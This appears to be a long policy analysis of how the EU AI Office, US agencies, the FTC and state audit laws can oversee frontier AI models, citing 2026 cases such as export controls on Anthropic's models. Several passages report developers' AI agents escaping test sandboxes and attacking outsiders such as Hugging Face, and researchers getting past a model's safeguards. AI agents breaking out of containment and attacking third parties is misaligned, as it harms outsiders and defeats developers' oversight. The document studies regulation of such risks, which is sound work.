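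On paper, the Office can demand far more access than AISI or CAISI can. But it has to specify which components it needs, on what conditions and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, if it wanted to know whether a developer can contain its agents, it would learn very little from prompting the finished model. It would have to ask for access to the test infrastructure, which requires already knowing roughly how such infrastructure works. It would then face the usual difficulties of drawing out a model's full ability and interpreting a small number of attempts.

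The Office also needs evaluators who are independent of the developers. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, or had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the organisations that know frontier models best learned about them by working with developers. METR, for example, has worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission doesn't have to reject an expert for such ties, but a developer could use them to attack the results. The independence rules therefore shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators.

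The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel without a public call for candidates, which would save time. Mätzler reports that the Commission has also filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser. The panel includes leading researchers, but experts on AI risk may not have run a week-long test of a model that attacks networks.

A developer can object to the Commission's choice of expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, a hard standard to satisfy. The developer could also challenge the access decision in the EU courts, as companies normally can with binding Commission decisions. It would generally have to grant access while the case was pending unless a judge suspended the decision.

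According to Mondaq, the Office can also inspect a provider's premises and interview people there when it investigates AI systems that the provider built on its own model, such as ChatGPT. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent power for investigating the model itself. European officials also cannot force entry to an office in San Francisco, so they would need the company's consent to visit the place where most of the testing happens.

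### Requiring a change

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to take steps to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply.

The power to require compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative. Oddly, the wording omits Article 55, which contains the special duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". On a literal reading, the Office cannot order a frontier developer to improve its safeguards until it has evaluated the model, however bad the developer's documents look.

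The Office therefore needs the technical capacity to evaluate a model before it can legally order the developer to fix it, which is one of its most useful powers. Without an evaluation, the Commission could still restrict the model or fine the developer for breaching Article 55. Both are harsher than ordering a fix, and it would be strange if the law made them easier, so a court might interpret the evaluation requirement less strictly.

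In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only an initial finding that the developer broke the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, opposed this power when the Commission consulted on a draft in April. It argued that the Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, that an implementing regulation cannot add new powers, and that the draft gave developers no right to be heard first. The Commission kept the power, and the article that grants it still does not mention a hearing. The first developer to receive such an order would probably make the same arguments in court.

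CCIA Europe also warned that interim measures could disrupt the many products built on a model and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. Recalling an open-source model might be unworkable too. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

If a developer offers during its talks with the Office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter without an order. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often change their conduct in return for an end to the investigation. The Office must judge whether the promised measures would work and later check that the developer carried them out. If the developer did not, the Commission can reopen the case.

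### The fine

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the Act, refused or falsified information, denied access to a model, or ignored a required measure. The maximum for a provider with worldwide annual turnover T is

$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03 \times T,\ €15\text{ million})$$

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
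|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million | 3.75% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four offences, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. If the maximum for refusing were lower, a developer with something serious to hide could save money by not cooperating.

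The €15 million floor affects small companies most. For a large one, 3% of turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model early might accept the risk of a fine, especially as the Commission will not always impose the maximum. The law also bases the maximum on turnover from the preceding financial year, so if a developer's revenue grew from €20 billion to €60 billion in a year, the maximum would still be €600 million, or 1% of its current revenue. For a company growing that fast, losing access to the European market is a greater threat than a fine.

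Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see unredacted documents if they agree to keep them secret. This stage is the developer's best opportunity to challenge the technical evidence, for example by arguing that the test was unrealistic or that the evaluators misconfigured the model. The Office needs staff who can answer such arguments.

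The company can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the offence to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission therefore has little legal reason to hurry, even though the model might be obsolete before the case ends.

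In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings is the formal step that can lead to a fine, but it would not mean that either company had broken the law.

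### Tests before release

Any fine over the summer's attacks would depend on the scope of the AI Act's exemption for pre-release research. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers testing, and the agents attacked outsiders during testing.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who read the Act differently. The official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said that the Act applies if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This policy is sensible because the reason for exempting research disappears once an experiment harms somebody outside the laboratory. But it is harder to find in the Act's text, which defines models by what their developers use them for and whether they are on the market.

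Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument would be strongest if the developer was already selling the model or a close relative of it in Europe, because the exemption covers only models that are not yet on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, was on sale in the EU by then, OpenAI could not easily describe the whole incident as research on an unreleased product. It would still be unclear whether the exemption covered the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

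A fine would also be harder to justify because the agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The Commission could argue that OpenAI was already bound by the duties, which had applied for almost a year. OpenAI could reply that nobody should be fined for conduct that took place before the fines applied. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining weaknesses that continued after 2 August, or a misleading answer to its questions.

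Even if the Commission wins these arguments, under its official's reading the Act would apply only after an agent had escaped and caused harm in Europe. Until then, the Office could not order a developer to build a stronger sandbox or watch its test agents more closely. The August requests included questions about sandboxes, and if the rules do not cover testing, a developer could object that those questions are irrelevant to its compliance.

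The duty to notify the Commission begins once a provider knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Virkkunen has argued more broadly that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. Notification gives the Office some warning but no right to see how the developer is testing the model.

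Legislators could close the gap by narrowing the exemption, for example so that it no longer covers models above a certain capability or tests that connect agents to the internet. This would also burden some harmless research, which the exemption was meant to protect. However, a duty limited to the few companies that run thousands of capable agents would affect almost no universities.

### Pressure from Washington

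President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a law other than the AI Act, The Next Web reports. Bloomberg expects formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also American companies, to raise tensions between the US and the EU again.

The EU exports more than €500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to about €5 billion a year if trade stayed the same. That is more than eight times the largest possible fine on a developer with €20 billion in turnover. European exporters with no connection to AI would bear part of the cost and would ask their governments to explain why.

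The July fine shows that the Commission will sometimes act despite this pressure, but it had years of experience in competition cases against Google. In its first AI case, it would be defending a new law, an untested reading of the research exemption and technical findings that few people in Brussels can check. Political pressure is easier to resist when the evidence is strong, so the Office's limited capacity also weakens the Commission's will to use its powers. The public record does not show how much of the delay since August came from pressure from Washington, the difficulty of the case or a staff shortage.

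### Acting early or talking first

Christoph argues for early and visible enforcement, based on the EU's experience with the Digital Services Act. The Act's main duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously. He warns that if talks with AI developers produce only vague assurances, the companies will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation.

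The Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, two years after it opened proceedings. That precedent is a reason to open cases early and not to expect quick results. At the same speed, a case against OpenAI that began in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when the models involved would be several generations old, so it would serve mainly as a warning about future models.

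Visible enforcement could also reassure a developer that its rivals are following the rules. The August requests offered little such reassurance, because the Commission did not name the recipients or publish their answers.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others asked EU leaders in November to follow up the requests with every measure the Act allows, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also asked them to build the capacity to verify what developers report, such as computing use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The second demand is more important, because a regulator that escalates without being able to check those declarations may punish companies that report their problems and miss those that hide them.

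The Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. There are good reasons to start with talks. An engineer may explain a weakness in a meeting but leave it out of a written answer that lawyers have checked for anything that could lead to a fine. Talks also let a small office learn how several companies work before it commits most of its experts to one lawsuit. A binding promise can fix a problem in months, while a court fight over a fine may last years. And if the Commission lost its first case because it had misread the exemption or run a poor test, developers would contest the next one.

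The record from 2026 gives little reason to rely on dialogue alone. The Office had been talking to developers for a year when the developers' AI agents attacked outsiders, and it still learned of some incidents from newspapers. The talks may have prevented other problems that never became public, but people outside the talks cannot check that.

The Commission could set a public deadline for each dialogue and open proceedings if the developer had not offered a specific, checkable commitment by then. OpenAI and Anthropic would be reasonable first cases because both have admitted that the incidents happened, so the Office would not need to prove a disputed test result. The Office could focus on whether their monitoring and sandboxes have improved, and use its power to demand access if their answers left this unclear.

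## How the US government acted on particular models in 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline in about a day. The White House then asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. No US law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model. The European Commission spent that autumn sending questions to both companies.

### Four days on the market

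Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. It sold Fable to the public with its strongest safeguards yet, and gave Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to protect computer systems. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

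On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report by researchers who had got past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

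The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the export rule did not cover.

### Stretching an export law

Commerce sent the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department fairly regularly sends such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented.

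The letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

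Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but the legal argument looks weaker. Commerce had apparently never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Foreign users also never receive the model, because they only send requests to a server and get answers back. Commerce had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access to software was not an export. A rule about intelligence services in a few countries also does not obviously justify requiring a licence for an office worker in Canada.

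An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the order before the end of the month, so a court may never rule on the argument. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, still expects the order to have a lasting effect, arguing that each such decision becomes a precedent and that enough precedents can work like a rule that nobody had a chance to comment on.

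### Who decided

The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The officials decided to block access, and President Trump signed off. Transformer, citing Politico, lists the officials who took part in the discussions, including Bessent, Howard Lutnick, Sean Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, is not on the list, but he held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

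CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before it went offline. At a House hearing in July, Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that assessment was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said there had been no interagency review, because an is-informed letter does not require one.

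Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes this harder to understand, because it claims that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials may still have thought the safeguards too weak for such a capable model, but if so, somebody outside CAISI probably made that judgement. CAISI has not publicly given its own account. On the day Fable launched, the Wall Street Journal had reported the halt to CAISI's published assessments.

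### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

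The administration thought Anthropic had handled the warning badly. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official. David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, said the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to cooperate. Fortune (2026) reports that senior officials called the controls a last resort.

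Hoefer mentions another possible reason. A report from a single source suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would make an export control a more natural response, but Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

The public evidence on the Amazon report favours Anthropic, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or someone it briefed. The officials' decision is easier to defend as a judgement made under pressure. Several large companies had warned them, and if the warning was right, every extra hour gave criminals more time with a powerful hacking tool. But the officials could have prepared before that Friday. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic had also said openly that people would probably find some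 ways around Fable's safeguards, so the two sides could have agreed beforehand how to respond.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts as 18 days after he imposed them. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

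Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, provide computing power and staff for government tests, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

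CAISI's tests of the new classifier may therefore have helped to end the controls, even though its earlier tests apparently did little to prevent them. The evidence that the new tests helped is weak. Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. A good test result could have persuaded officials, or they could have used it to justify doing what Bessent and Wiles already wanted.

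### The delay to GPT-5.6

The administration had meanwhile asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. The request came from Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. A source attributed the request to GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

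On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI could legally have refused these restrictions, but Anthropic's models had been offline for almost two weeks. OpenAI described the companies more mildly, as partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". In its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, it objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". OpenAI's system card rates the model High for cybersecurity risk, one level below Critical.

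CAISI carried out the evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had told the company it could go ahead. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

CAISI did not publish its findings, and nothing on the public record shows that they changed the model or its release date. Altman had told employees in June that he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks later", and the release came at roughly that time. The public timetable doesn't show whether the tests found nothing that justified a longer delay or found a problem that nobody acted on.

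In July a White House official denied that the government had approved anything, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." But a week earlier Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In June another official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. A developer with such a model would be unwise to rely on the July denial alone.

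Two days after GPT-5.6's public launch, OpenAI agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began attacking Hugging Face. Officials had worried about what outsiders might do with the model. The model could pass a review of its safeguards without anyone examining how OpenAI contained it during internal tests.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 12–30 June, with Mythos partly restored on 26 June | 26 June–9 July |
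| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | None, only a request |
| Who acted | Commerce, after White House discussions and reportedly with Trump's approval | Two White House offices, with Lutnick involved |
| What CAISI tested | Apparently the model, and both sets of safeguards according to Anthropic | The model, before its wide release |
| What came before the end | A new classifier, company commitments and pressure from senior officials | More tests and meetings with officials |
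| Sign that tests changed the outcome | None when the controls began, possibly some when they ended | None in public |

### A fast but clumsy power

The Anthropic case shows that a government can stop a model within hours using a law not written for AI. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, and they do not let Commerce order a developer to improve a filter or repeat a test. The department therefore had to restrict the whole model and then negotiate the fix. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a "blunt tool".

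American officials could act on a model without showing anyone an evaluation. Their technical advisers had some of the relevant knowledge, but no rule required the officials to use it or explain why they disagreed. Europe has nearly the opposite problem, since the AI Office may have to evaluate a model before it can order a fix.

The two parts of Commerce also have very different resources. Kessler's bureau wants its enforcement budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million, an increase almost 18 times CAISI's annual appropriation. When a congressman asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

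Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process fair, transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Such a law could let officials suspend a model for a few days after a credible warning, but require a written finding from CAISI to extend the suspension. Officials could then act almost as quickly as they did in June, and CAISI's tests would have a definite role. CAISI would have to reach a finding within days, which is more realistic if it has already tested the model, as it seems to have done with Fable.

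### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an order on AI security on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director consults other officials and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
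2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold. The NSA's director makes the designation.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) places the 30-day period before public release. The order itself places it before trusted partners receive the model, so the public could wait longer. If a developer used all 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview, as long as GPT-5.6's, the process would take 43 days.

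Classified tests have an advantage over public ones because they are unlikely to end up in a model's training data. But these tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold if it was poor at cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps, such as a major developer refusing to take part or a review too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

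This part of the order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that some officials wanted traditional national security agencies to handle such work. But CAISI tested GPT-5.6 a few weeks later, and Transformer expected CAISI to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. Its existing agreements with the developers were also an advantage.

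The NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it, which the Federation of American Scientists sees as a weakness. The American road-safety agency also sets and applies its own standards for cars, but it works in public, so a manufacturer or an independent engineer can show that it made a mistake. Very few people outside government could show a mistake in a classified benchmark.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none. The choice of partners has commercial consequences. The companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had almost two weeks with a model that their competitors could not use, and a company left out had no published standard to cite in an appeal.

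### How voluntary the framework is

The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The developers that helped to design it presumably know its contents, but a smaller company that builds a powerful model may not. Congress also cannot easily judge whether the framework works.

The order states that Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. JURIST reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, criticised the order for letting companies keep releasing powerful systems. But another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that his bureau could restrict the models of companies that ignored the order's process.

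Developers may join voluntarily, but they have reason to fear the consequences of refusing. This could get the government more access than a purely voluntary scheme would. However, developers can't be sure what counts as cooperation, and an administration could easily treat a company it dislikes more harshly. Just Security noted that some people already suspected such treatment in Anthropic's case, because the War Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Sacks denied that the export controls were connected to that dispute.

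### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their AI systems behave as the designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure their tools do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The Associated Press reports that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

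These commitments only require companies to make an effort, and a company that broke them would face no legal penalty. The audit standard is also weak because it measures a system against its designer's intentions, so a model with poor protections against misuse could pass if its designer had never intended better ones. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check that companies were using the auditors properly.

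Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on keeping the United States ahead in AI and federal dealings with companies, consumers and other groups. It reports to Trump and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the War Department's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

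Trump announced no duty for the group to test models or audit compliance with the accord. Kupor is still well placed to help agencies recruit testers. Executive Order 14409 had already directed his office to expand a programme for hiring cybersecurity specialists. But none of the group's four leaders is from CAISI or NIST, so the people who know most about the tests would again advise from outside the group.

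### The FTC and general consumer law

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency, led by Ferguson, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can act without a new AI law because Section 5 of the FTC Act already bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer could be liable, for example, if it told customers that its agents were securely contained and its own records showed otherwise. The FTC can also compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions, which CAISI cannot do.

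That kind of case requires less technical capacity than a frontier evaluation. Investigators could compare a public claim with internal emails and security alerts, and hire an expert to interpret the difficult parts. The FTC has built cases this way for years against companies that promised good data security and didn't provide it. Many ended in settlements that required regular outside assessments for 20 years.

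Section 5 of the FTC Act is poorly suited to some other problems. It is hard to accuse a company of deception if it made no specific promise. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show substantial injury to consumers, and an attack on another company's servers may not qualify. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, although it can seek penalties if the company later violates a settlement. An investigation can take years, and any punishment would mostly be for past conduct.

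Ferguson's two positions could also conflict, because the FTC may have to bring a case that slows an American developer, while the Super Intelligence Force exists to keep American developers ahead. The investigation might still produce strong results, but a settlement with light terms would make people wonder whether his role with the Force had influenced it.

### What new laws would add

Several proposals in Congress and from outside experts would give officials specific powers to replace some of this improvisation. The proposals differ greatly in how much officials would have to know about the models.

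| Proposal | Power it would create | What officials would need to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce could regulate remote use of items covered by export rules | Which models and users are dangerous enough to restrict |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | Mandatory evaluation of certain models before deployment | Whether an evaluation would detect discrimination |
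| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | NSA review, with recommendations a developer must generally follow before release | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks within 30 to 60 days |
| Senator Kelly's framework | Agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each | Where serious danger begins and which protections reduce it |
| A separate agency | One body could write rules and enforce them | Most of the above, with newly hired staff |

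The Remote Access Security Act would need the least new expertise. It would settle whether Commerce can treat remote use of a model much like an export, and Mayer Brown cites the bill as a sign that existing law does not give Commerce that power. But if the act had been in force in June, the same rushed decision would have had a firmer legal basis but no better evidence.

The Civil Rights Act, which the Congressional Research Service cites as an example of a bill that would require evaluation before deployment, deals with a different kind of harm. People who can tell whether a model treats job applicants fairly usually can't tell whether it can take over a company's network, so an agency with both duties would need two sets of specialists.

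Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, the NSA would have formally reviewed Fable before its launch. That review might have prevented a surprise two days after launch, but no review can find every bypass, and thousands of hours of testing had already missed the one Amazon reported. The government would still need a fair way to handle discoveries made after release.

Kelly's hazard levels could help with that, because officials and developers would know in advance how serious a problem had to be before the government acted. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a similar scale for jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure.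 Agencies could borrow the scale, but they would need their own experts to set the cut-offs, since the companies drafting it would benefit from lenient ones.

Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new expert agency, and Kornbluh proposes giving such an agency its own funding source. If one agency had both tested models and decided what to do about them in June, it would have found it harder to ignore its own results. But a new agency would take time to build and would probably recruit from CAISI first. Unless Congress let it take over CAISI's staff and agreements, the government could be less able to test models during the agency's first year or two than it is now.

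## Outside auditors and state regulators

A government can require developers to hire competent outside auditors instead of building a new agency. The legislature sets the duty, a public office licenses or appoints the auditors, and the auditors supply the staff and skill. Illinois has passed such a law for frontier AI, and California has built part of such a system. The White House accord also relies on auditors.

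How well outside auditing works depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who decides what the auditor may see, who reads the findings and who has to act on them. A developer that controls most of these steps can get a mild report without any dishonesty, because it can pick an agreeable auditor and keep unfavorable findings private.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party to audit them every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

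Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor, and the audit rules don't require any official to approve the choice. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few contractors.

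The law is stronger on access. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. METR worked under similar limits at OpenAI. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

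The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Those rules require each developer to write and follow a framework with capability thresholds it sets itself, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company with very lax thresholds. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which may reveal more. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor might have asked who had the authority to stop a test after an alert like the one on 27 June.

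The developer then redacts the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and the redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and the most serious findings would often involve one of these. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the redactions still apply. Another clause exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public-records requests. This suggests that they may sometimes obtain one, perhaps during an investigation, but the audit rules give them no routine right to it.

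The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it breaks the law if it does not comply with its own framework. An audit that finds noncompliance could therefore lead to a penalty.

### California's voluntary system

In 2025, California's legislature considered a version of its frontier AI law that would have required audits from 2030, but the bill's author dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

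SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organisations charge the companies they assess market rates. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers a reason to buy an audit and to prefer a favourable one that they can show a court.

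According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a standards commission with members from business, academia and civil society. The final law instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs their knowledge, but this means the companies will help write the criteria for the people who check them.

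AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company's controls comply with state law. From 2029, auditors must join a public registry before selling such audits. Applicants submit their certifications, their operating procedure and a description of at most 500 words, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The text also requires audit teams to be competent, but it doesn't require the agency to examine them before they register.

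The independence rules are more specific. Auditors can't review a system they helped design, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can discuss a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

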